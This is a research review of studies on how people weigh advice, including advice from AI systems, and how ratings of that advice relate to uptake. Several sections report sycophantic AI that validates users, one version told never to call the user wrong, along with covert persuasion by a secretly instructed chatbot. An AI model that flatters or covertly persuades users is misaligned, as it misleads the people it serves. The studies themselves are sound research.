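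Judging sources by one's own opinion can also produce the overconfidence that caused the damage in the designer's case. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2021) models people who learn how accurate their sources are by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. Slight biases in that reasoning can make people differ widely in whom they trust and become too confident in themselves. Seeing a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help, because people judge all of them by the same biased standard.

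### Other explanations for discounting

Perhaps people favour their own answer because they know the reasons for it and can't see the advisor's. The designer remembers how she arrived at 100 hours, but she can't see how the advisor arrived at 140. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this by deceiving people about which answer was theirs. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then went through the questions again, with their earlier answer shown beside another participant's. On the sixth question, the researchers showed a made-up number as the person's own answer and the person's real answer as somebody else's.

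Three quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed. If they had been relying on the reasons behind their original estimate, they should have found the supposed advice unusually convincing. In this and three further experiments, people instead favoured whichever number they believed was theirs. They might have quickly invented reasons for that number, but this is less likely because time pressure in one experiment didn't weaken the preference.

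People may also discount advice because of anchoring, meaning that they start from their own first estimate and don't adjust far enough away from it. Wang and Du (2018) object in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* that people still discount advice they receive before seeing the question, when they have no first estimate to anchor on. Trouche and colleagues add that anchoring effects usually fade quickly, whereas discounting persists after people have spent time on other tasks. Neither objection rules out some anchoring in the ordinary case where the person answers first.

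Trouche and colleagues propose that people are cautious about what others tell them. Other people have their own interests and may mislead, so it is safer to favour one's existing beliefs until there is some sign that the source is competent and honest, or until it offers a good argument. Jaquiery describes an experiment on this kind of caution in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*. Seventeen people estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors who generated their advice in the same way. Participants were told that one advisor would always do its best and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. They rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving a final answer. When they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. The sample is tiny, but an earlier version of the experiment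 had the same result.

Researchers disagree about whether discounting advice is a mistake or sensible caution. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, say that we waste information from other people, which they describe as easy to get and reliable. Jaquiery accepts that participants in advice experiments would earn more by listening more, but argues that outside the experiments, trusting too easily can be very harmful. *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, another chapter of Jaquiery's work, simulates populations in which strategies for using advice evolve. In these simulations, a fixed tendency to favour one's own information can evolve when, for instance, advisors don't always try to help.

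Both sides can be right, because a habit of caution may help people over a lifetime of dealing with others and still make their judgments less accurate when an advisor is honest and well informed. The evolutionary argument explains why the designer might start out wary of an assistant, but it doesn't make 114 hours a good quote or justify staying wary once the assistant has a good record.

The remaining possibility is that people dislike being contradicted. The designer could accept the estimate of 140 hours, use it in her quote, and still give the reply a thumbs-down because it upset her. Of the explanations considered here, only this one predicts lower ratings without lower uptake.

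People can rate one advisor higher than another without acting differently on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants gave the quality of an AI system's advice an average rating of 3.72, against 2.63 for a human advisor's, and found the AI less annoying. Yet their incentivised behaviour was much the same with either advisor. The study compared types of advisor, not agreement with disagreement, and neither type changed behaviour, so there was little room for higher ratings to increase uptake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy about personal conflicts increased both trust in the AI and reliance on it. That fits the single-cause account, but people could also come to rely on an assistant because they enjoy its approval.

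### One cause or two

Wang and Du's three studies show why the penalties to trust and uptake might overlap without being identical. In these judge-advisor experiments, participants estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass, and rated their own accuracy and the quality of the advice. They tended to give advice more weight when they rated it higher, and less when they rated their own accuracy higher. When the researchers described the advisor as a trained expert rather than an untrained novice, trust rose from 1.75 to 3.88 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the weight of advice rose from 0.20 to 0.51. The expert's advice was also more accurate and closer to participants' own estimates. When the researchers blurred the photographs, participants became less sure of themselves and gave advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for clear photographs, but their rating of the advice hardly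 changed.

Uptake depends on people's opinion of the advice and their confidence in their own judgment. A low opinion of the advice would reduce both ratings and uptake, while overconfidence could reduce uptake without changing the rating. However, participants rated the advice after deciding how far to follow it, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their decisions.

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by giving people reliable feedback on accuracy and checking whether both penalties shrink together. In the designer's yes-or-no example, learning that the assistant was right raises the chance that it is good to 64%, and learning that it was wrong lowers the chance to 17%, whether or not the assistant agreed with her. If agreement affects ratings and uptake only as a clue to quality, a clear record of accuracy should remove both effects.

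| Explanation | Effect of disagreement on ratings | Effect on uptake | After reliable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement used as evidence of quality | Lower | Lower | Both effects shrink |
| Access only to one's own reasons | Lower if the advice looks unsupported | Lower | Both may shrink, since a good record can stand in for reasons |
| Anchoring | None | Lower | The effect on uptake remains |
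| Caution about bad advisors | Lower | Lower | Both shrink if the advisor has a good record |
| Dislike of contradiction | Lower | None | The effect on ratings remains |

Feedback on an advisor's accuracy can't alone show whether people discount disagreeing advice because they infer that it is poor or because they are cautious about advice in general, since a good record should reduce both concerns. Varying how honest the advisor seems, as Jaquiery did, would help separate these explanations. Showing some participants the advisor's reasoning would test whether people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it.

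Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment is the closest anyone has come to this test. Without feedback, an advisor's rate of agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings and 6% of the variation in influence. With feedback, the figures were 6% and 1%. Both effects shrank, as the single-cause account predicts, but neither disappeared, and with only 23 people in each group, neither reduction was statistically significant. The third experiment gave clearer results. Feedback partly reversed the order of the advisors for both ratings and influence. With feedback, the advisor who mostly endorsed what participants were already sure of received the lowest ratings and had the least influence.

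The agreement effect that persisted even when participants received feedback is hard to interpret. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people value agreement for its own sake. But if people merely liked agreement, it should have affected their ratings of advisors and not the advisors' influence, and it affected both. Participants may have made imperfect use of the feedback, since the tone indicated whether their own final answer was right and they had to infer whether the advisor had been right. The ratings also combined likeability, accuracy and trustworthiness in one score, which could hide a dislike of contradiction.

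Other evidence suggests that part of the uptake penalty does not come from misjudging the advisor. In experiments by Zonca and colleagues, people did not weight advice better overall when they knew both parties' accuracy. Trouche and colleagues report that Soll and Mannes found people overrate their own ability relative to their advisors', but discount advice more than this explains. The overconfidence in the worked example can therefore explain only part of the penalty.

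A better test would show participants how accurate they and the advisor were after every question, and ask separately how accurate and how pleasant the advice was. It would also need to include useful disagreement. If the designer came to rate a correcting assistant as highly as an agreeing one but still quoted 114 hours, something other than distrust would explain the remaining 26 hours.

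## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice they disagree with

Most of the classic advice experiments gave students other people's guesses about unimportant questions. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports a test of the same design on 157 British family doctors. The doctors read descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients and estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have bowel cancer. They then saw the figure from QCancer, a statistical risk calculator, and gave a second estimate.

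The doctors gave the calculator an average weight of 0.54. On average, their first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from its figure, and the doctors then moved 10.2 points towards it. They ignored the calculator in 29% of their responses, adopted its figure outright in 27%, and ended up near the midpoint between the two estimates in only 12%.

The further the calculator's figure was from the doctors' own, the more they moved towards it, although the increase slowed slightly at large distances. Even strong disagreement didn't make them dismiss it. By contrast, Pálfi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which experienced doctors claimed to ignore such an algorithm when it conflicted with their judgement. Half of the doctors in the experiment also read how the calculator's makers had developed and tested it on large groups of patients, but this made no detectable difference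 to how far they moved.

The advice came from a calculator that produced one number and couldn't discuss it. Whether a weight of 0.54 was enough depends on how much more accurate the calculator was than the doctors, but it is well above the weights students usually give to other people's guesses.

### A pension recommendation

Pension planning is closer to what people now ask AI assistants about. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All of them had workplace pensions that they invested themselves. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

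Participants were randomly assigned to see a recommendation from one of two OpenAI models from spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio had 60% of the money in high-risk products, and GPT-4o's had 20%. Participants who saw the riskier portfolio finished with about 14 percentage points more in those products than those who saw the cautious one. Across all eleven products, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to participants' final portfolios.

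The researchers also calculated each person's weight of advice, using a version of the measure adapted to eleven numbers at once. The average weight was 0.41. About a fifth of participants changed nothing, and the rest gave the recommendation an average weight of 0.51.

Choi and colleagues measured the distance between each portfolio and the recommendation to see how the response varied with disagreement. Someone with everything in the guaranteed product who saw the riskier portfolio would start at a distance of about 0.99. The average distance fell 21%, from 0.52 to 0.41. This is a smaller fall than you might expect from the weight of 0.41, because people also made changes that the AI hadn't recommended. The coefficient relating each person's distance after the advice to their distance before it was 0.925, so someone who started 0.10 further from the recommendation than another person typically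 ended 0.0925 further away.

The coefficient of 0.925 compares people who started at different distances, so subtracting it from 1 does not show that people gave the advice a weight of 0.075. The coefficient would have been 0.79 if everyone had closed 21% of their distance, and 1 if everyone had closed the same absolute distance, however large. The margin of error around 0.925 includes 1 but excludes 0.79. The table applies both patterns to the study's averages.

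| Distance before advice | Distance after, if everyone closed 21% | Distance after, with a coefficient of 0.925 | Share closed, with a coefficient of 0.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.253 | 0.225 | 30% |
| 0.52 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 21% |
| 0.72 | 0.569 | 0.595 | 17% |

The amount people moved toward the recommendation didn't detectably grow with their distance from it, so those who disagreed more closed a smaller share of the gap. The doctors, by contrast, moved about two thirds of a point more for each extra point of disagreement. One likely reason is that a portfolio expresses a preference as well as a judgement. Someone who keeps everything in the guaranteed product may dislike risk, and learning that an AI system would take more of it is a weak reason to change. The experiment didn't assign people their starting portfolios, so it can't separate the effect of distance from other differences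 between people who started near the recommendation and people who started far from it.

It is hard to say that these savers lost anything by following the advice only partly, because the two recommendations produced no detectable difference in return relative to risk. But some participants had a poor reason for resisting. Asked afterwards, 27% said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have been overconfident, or they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

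### Personal AI and other advisors

The questions in Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game had correct answers, such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. When participants saw one source at a time, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the company's AI system, 0.55 to a personal AI assistant and 0.55 to a human expert. These estimates were uncertain enough that the three weights could easily be equal. When participants saw both AI recommendations together, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the company's system and 0.28 to the personal assistant.

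These weights come from pooling all the rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the participant's forecast. Averaging within each participant first gives lower weights and reverses the order, with 0.38 for the company's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. The study is therefore poor evidence for any ranking of advisors. The gap between the two sets of figures suggests that participants, unlike the pension savers, followed advice more closely when it was further from their own forecast. Perhaps the people furthest from the advice often knew they were guessing.

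People can also fail to use advice by never looking at it. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal assistant's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in these rounds.

### People who see themselves as experts

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared people who thought they were good with money to people who didn't. The 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, each with four or five options, two of them good. They chose an option, saw a message from an AI system and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended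 a good option that the participant hadn't picked, so the results show directly how often people follow advice that contradicts their own choice.

When the AI had advised on every decision, most participants accepted its contrary advice 73% of the time. The 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest accepted it far less often, and only 38% of the time when the AI had advised on every decision.

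Another group had an AI that sometimes withheld its advice. According to the instructions, it would make a recommendation when its input was likely to help, but it actually showed "No advice available" on two earlier decisions picked at random. On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts in this group accepted contrary advice 53% of the time, 15 percentage points more than self-rated experts who always received advice. The other participants accepted it 68% of the time, five points less than those who always received advice. The effect of selective advice differed between self-rated experts and others by a statistically significant amount, but the fall among the others could have been chance. People's actual skill, measured by how often their first choices were good, didn't predict how they responded to selective advice.

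The selective AI adviser seems to have kept experts as willing to accept advice as they were at the start, but not to have made them more willing. On questions they had initially got wrong, experts accepted 57% of the constant adviser's advice early on and 41% later. They accepted 61% of the selective adviser's advice early on and 67% later. These percentages come from only 182 answers, and the decline under constant advice was only marginally significant.

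Wolczynski and colleagues think the selective AI spared the experts some of the effort of weighing its advice against their own judgement. Experts who used it did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of acceptance, a small part of the difference. The constant AI may also have annoyed the experts. On the decisions where the selective AI stayed silent, the constant one recommended a good alternative, even to people whose choice was already good. The researchers found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had few experts to test this on.

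The web designer probably considers herself an expert on web projects, so the 38% may be closer to her case than the 73%. If the result carries over, she might stop paying attention to an assistant that suggested changes to every line of her plan before it pointed out the missing 40 hours. In an exploratory analysis, selective advising also improved the experts' final accuracy relative to other participants', which suggests that the experts were accepting advice they needed.

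### AI that argues its case

The strongest evidence that people will accept contrary views from AI comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the AI raised agreement by about 14 points in the first two experiments. The researchers paid elite competitive debaters to prepare and let them help choose the issues, and these debaters raised agreement by about 8 points, or 10 after coaching.

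Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking with professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

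Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open argument with arguments made during everyday chatbot conversations. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI system openly argued against their view.

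The one open conversation shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the side the AI argued for. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive three-question measure did show a small effect.

This difference seems due more to how little the covert group discussed the subject than to secrecy. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, and those who did usually saw only a brief mention. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to be positive about it. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open argument about basic income and 0.03 for the covert one. The topics differ, but this suggests that people need to be discussing a subject for an argument about it to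 have much effect. The designer would be discussing it, since she asked about the 100 hours herself.

Velez and colleagues used an open-source reward model to score two replies to each user message, one written under the covert instructions and one under the overt ones. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. This fits the idea that disagreement can change people's minds and still get lower ratings, but users hadn't necessarily asked about basic income, so the overt replies may have scored lower because they changed the subject.

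### How much the reasons matter

Unlike a pension recommendation, which is a column of percentages, a persuasive AI system keeps supplying reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much the volume of information matters by making the AI write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its effect on agreement fell by about four points, and it was then no more persuasive than the debaters.

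But adding a short explanation to a recommendation may make no difference. Half of the pension savers saw a paragraph explaining the AI's portfolio. Their final portfolios reflected 41% of the difference between recommendations, compared with 32% for savers who saw no explanation, a gap that could easily be chance.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether giving reasons for moral advice affects how much people follow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The 1,269 participants in the analysis first read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, either in full or without its argument.

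| Share who said that pushing is right | ChatGPT advised pushing | ChatGPT advised against |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect, but the argument had no detectable effect. The results were similar when the researchers attributed the same advice to a human moral advisor. Participants didn't give their own view before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't measure disagreement directly. But most people say that pushing is wrong, so the advice to push probably contradicted what many participants would otherwise have said.

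*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with a different result, in which Landes and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the reasons AI systems gave for moral advice. People seldom adopted badly justified advice.

The two findings are compatible because Krügel and colleagues compared a plausible argument with none, while Landes and colleagues compared better arguments with worse ones. People may assume that an unexplained recommendation has good enough reasons behind it and reject it only when they can see that the reasons are bad. The type of problem may matter too. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a moral dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice. The designer already has an answer and isn't looking for relief, so she may need to hear about the missing testing and revisions before she changes it. None of these studies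 compares giving a specific, checkable reason like that with giving only a number.

### Comparing numbers with opinions

The persuasion results look much larger than the pension results partly because researchers measure them differently. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale. If someone starts at 2 and the AI argues for 5, moving half a point closes about a sixth of the gap. That is a weight of about 0.17, compared with the average of 0.41 that pension savers gave a bare recommendation. The comparison is rough because the AI argued for a side and never named a point on the scale. Still, a change in opinion that counts as large in political research can amount to a modest weight of advice.

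The 21-percentage-point figure also depends on people's initial views. It comes from dividing people into two groups: supporters, and those who are neutral or opposed. When many people are close to the dividing line, a small shift in each person's view can move many of them into the other group.

Political opinions of this kind may also be easier to change than a professional's own estimate. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it. Their open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people who started with stronger views, although this depended on the method of analysis. Few people consider themselves experts on basic income, whereas the designer bases her figure on years of projects. The doctors' results show that expertise needn't prevent people from using contrary advice, but doctors who were more certain of their first estimate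 changed it less.

The persuasion experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people generally refuse to follow an AI system that contradicts them. They don't show that people use contrary advice well, because the policy questions had no correct answers to judge the changes against. Some participants may have changed their views too much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

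The AI's effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This would matter little to the designer, who needs the better estimate only until she sends her quote, but more to someone who has to keep following advice for years.

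## Experiments that record both approval and decisions

Most experiments on advice record either what people thought of it or what they did with it. Five studies from 2026 include some measure of both for AI systems, so they bear most directly on whether people both rate useful disagreement lower and follow it less. They measure uptake by whether opinions changed, how far apart people's choices ended up, how much money people gave away or which advisor they would use for a new task. These measures are looser than weight of advice, which none of the five reports.

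### The gap between accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. The default version got no extra instructions. They told two sycophantic versions to validate the user, one mildly and the other strongly, with an instruction never to call the user wrong.

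The researchers first checked that the instructions worked. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary exam questions with no pressure, so the instructions had changed how easily the model gave way without changing its knowledge. The default version was already quite agreeable. It sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option opinion questions, where a neutral model would do so about half the time.

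Next, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the four versions. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence before and after each discussion, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. Its average satisfaction score was still above the midpoint, at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default.

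The version that best kept hold of correct answers got the worst ratings, which Naveed and Fain call the accuracy-approval gap. The name can mislead, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the people giving the ratings were discussing proposals that have no correct answer, so nobody in the study preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, and the four versions didn't differ detectably. This doesn't show that the unpopular assistant had as much influence as the popular one, because the count includes people whose existing views hardened. In 28% of discussions with the default version, people ended up further from the neutral midpoint than they had started, which made up three quarters of all opinion changes with that version. With the accuracy-first version, the figure was 19%, or about half of the changes.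 These are raw percentages without a statistical test.

Two other results are consistent with this. The accuracy-first version shifted people about 0.36 of a point further towards disagreeing with the proposals than the default did. People also became less confident in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the default, although this result was borderline after correction for the number of outcomes tested. So people who liked the assistant less don't seem to have ignored it. They changed their opinions about as often, but in a somewhat different direction. This design can't show whether their new opinions were any better.

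The second part of the study had a clearer standard of quality. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. They drafted each email alone, then revised it after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, which could comment but not rewrite. An automated grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. People who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words, compared with 9 for the default. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version had commented.

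That is weak evidence that frank feedback has no benefit. The task was easy, and there is little to criticize in a complaint about headphones. The paper also reports ratings only for the discussions, so we don't know whether people minded getting franker comments on their own writing.

A bigger problem is that the accuracy-first instructions also changed the assistant's manner. They told the model to skip unnecessary praise, stop once it had made its point, flag flaws that nobody had asked about and not soften corrections so much that they became unclear. Any of these might irritate a user even when the assistant agreed with them. Respect fell the most, which seems more like a reaction to manner than to content. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

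### Agreement when the tone varies separately

An earlier experiment did separate them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. Half of the replies of each kind were warm and humanlike, and half were neutral and machine-like.

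Endorsement raised the reply's rated quality by 0.64 on a seven-point scale, and people's willingness to return for advice by 0.83. The reply's style had no detectable effect on either. This is the best evidence in the five studies that people rate replies lower for disagreement itself. It leaves the question about the accuracy-first assistant partly open, because a neutral, machine-like reply differs from a blunt one.

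In a second experiment, some of the 801 participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, but its endorsement influenced them just as much.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system over eight rounds of live chat. The agreeing version endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. It scored 0.46 points higher than the disapproving version on quality, about 0.44 higher on trust and 0.61 higher on willingness to return. Its users also felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. When asked to write a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who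 had received endorsement.

This appears to support the hypothesis, since people rated the assistant lower when it disagreed with them, and its agreement made their behaviour worse. The evidence on ratings is strong. The evidence on uptake is weaker because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no group that received no advice. The one-point difference in feeling right could mean that endorsement made people surer, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. If disapproval explains much of the difference, people were using advice that they rated lower, so disagreement reduced ratings without much sign of reducing uptake. The researchers had tried a "neutral" reply in development and found that people often took it as mild endorsement, so a middle condition would have been hard to build.

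The experiments also differ in how useful the disagreement was. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had already judged the person to be wrong, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones, and some of those 800 people presumably didn't owe anyone an apology.

### Slanted advice that still brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether two people leaning in opposite directions end up further apart after consulting the same assistant, as they would if agreeable advice just pushed each of them further the way they were already going. In their experiment, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and what a taxpayer would owe under a given set of tax bands. After saying which way they were leaning, participants had no chat, a chat of about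 three minutes with a default assistant, or a chat with an assistant instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Of the considerations the default assistant raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Without a chat, the final choices of people with opposite leanings differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. A chat with the default assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though its advice favored the user's leaning. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller, which could be chance.

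Closing the gap isn't an improvement in itself, since people who feel differently about risk ought to invest differently. But the default chat also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in the tasks with a correct answer.

The most likely reason is that a slanted conversation can still be informative. More than a third of the default assistant's considerations went against the user's leaning, and it also supplied facts. People with opposite leanings ended up closer together when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing points, stated more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. Time spent chatting made no difference. These are correlations, but they fit the case of the web designer. The assistant could praise her planning, call 100 hours a sensible start and then ask whether she has counted testing. That reply would score as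 sycophantic but might still raise her quote. However, there was no sign that praise made people more receptive to criticism. Opposing points had about the same association with people's choices whether the assistant gave many supporting points alongside them or few.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, added sycophancy lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 and enjoyment by 0.03 on five-point scales. It also lowered the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points from about 65%, although that last difference could be due to chance. These differences are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the usefulness rating by 0.18. But the hypothesis requires sycophancy to raise ratings, and here the more sycophantic version got slightly worse ratings while also helping people's decisions less.

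However, the experiment had no version that was less agreeable than the default, so it shows how approval changes when an assistant flatters more, but not when it flatters less.

Few people predicted the main result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% predicted that it would drive people with opposite leanings further apart, and only 10% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did. Nearly three quarters of those who expected people to come together thought that sycophancy would backfire, so more of it would bring people even closer. In fact, adding more almost eliminated the effect. Only 2.4% of the specialists correctly predicted both the effect and the direction in which it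 would change as sycophancy increased.

The survey asked about sycophancy before it asked about choices, which may have pushed the predictions towards harm. Even so, the predictions were similar among senior and junior researchers and across fields. The specialists judged the assistant's language correctly but wrongly predicted its effect on people, which is a good reason not to treat a measure of slanted wording as a measure of harm.

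### The allowance users make

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a small model of users who know that the assistant shades its answers towards them. Suppose a designer expects a job to take 100 hours and a colleague expects it to take 180. The assistant's honest estimate is 140, but it shades its answer 10 hours towards whoever is asking, so it tells the designer 130 and the colleague 150.

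If both of them know about the habit, they can undo it. She adds 10 hours, the colleague subtracts 10, and each recovers the honest 140. If they then give that figure a weight of 0.35, she ends at 114 and the colleague at 166, and the distance between them falls from 80 hours to 52. An honest assistant that they knew to be honest would have had exactly the same effect. In general:

change in the gap = weight × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

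Only the difference between actual and expected slant matters, so sycophancy drops out of the formula when users fully expect it. The table shows other cases, again with a weight of 0.35.

| Actual slant | Expected slant | She hears | She ends at | Colleague ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 130 | 114 | 166 | 52 |
| 30 hours | 10 hours | 110 | 107 | 173 | 66 |
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 130 | 110.5 | 169.5 | 59 |
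| 0 hours | 10 hours | 140 | 117.5 | 162.5 | 45 |

The row with a slant of 30 hours corresponds to the experiment's more sycophantic assistant, which flattered people more than they were used to. The row where users expect no slant describes users who take the assistant's answers at face value.

The bottom row shows a case the experiment didn't include, in which the assistant has become franker but users still expect flattery. They read an unflattering 140 as 150 because they assume the assistant is holding back. Disagreement from an assistant known for agreeing would then carry extra weight, at least until people learned that it had changed. If the model is right, a franker assistant would at first gain uptake rather than lose it.

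Users who correctly allow for the assistant's average slant still lose information. In the full model, they don't know exactly how much the assistant is slanting on a given occasion, and the less predictable the slant, the less weight they should give to anything it tells them. The designer might be right that the assistant understates the hours by 10 on average and still learn less from it than from an honest one, because an answer of 130 could mean 130 or 150.

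The evidence that real users make this allowance is indirect, because nobody asked participants how much flattery they expected. The default chat brought people together more if they used AI tools at least weekly, as the model predicts for users who have learned what assistants are like. But frequent users also found the chats more useful and enjoyable, and they probably differ from other people in many other ways.

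In other experiments, people seem to make much less allowance for an AI's tendency to agree. Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the conflict experiments often described the agreeing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their second experiment, endorsement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Warning people may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same measures of feeling right and willingness to repair, and its title gives the result. Users can evidently learn that an assistant flatters people without working out how far off its answer to them was. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves cite a less reassuring finding from Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias in a puzzle where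 people try to discover a hidden rule.

How people use an assistant's advice may depend on what they can check it against. Someone estimating a tax bill can compare the assistant's argument with the tax bands on the screen. But a person describing a quarrel has usually supplied every fact the assistant has, so its reply contains little that could correct a one-sided account, and it may also be the answer they were hoping for. The thirty-decision experiment found no detectable difference between moral tasks and the rest, but its moral tasks were things like sharing a few dollars with a stranger, which is not much like falling out with a friend.

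### High ratings without extra influence

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people rated AI advice well above human advice but chose to donate similar amounts after either. Maier and colleagues entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others did not discuss it with anyone. The researchers truthfully told everyone what kind of advisor they had and that the money was real.

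The AI was rated about 0.9 standard deviations higher than human advisors on trustworthiness, persuasiveness and quality of advice. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could all be due to chance.

A simple explanation for this result is that the two kinds of advisor recommended about the same amount. When the AI suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, and the human advisors suggested £35.90. Someone who followed either perfectly would have donated about the same sum, so the result doesn't prove that approval and influence are unrelated.

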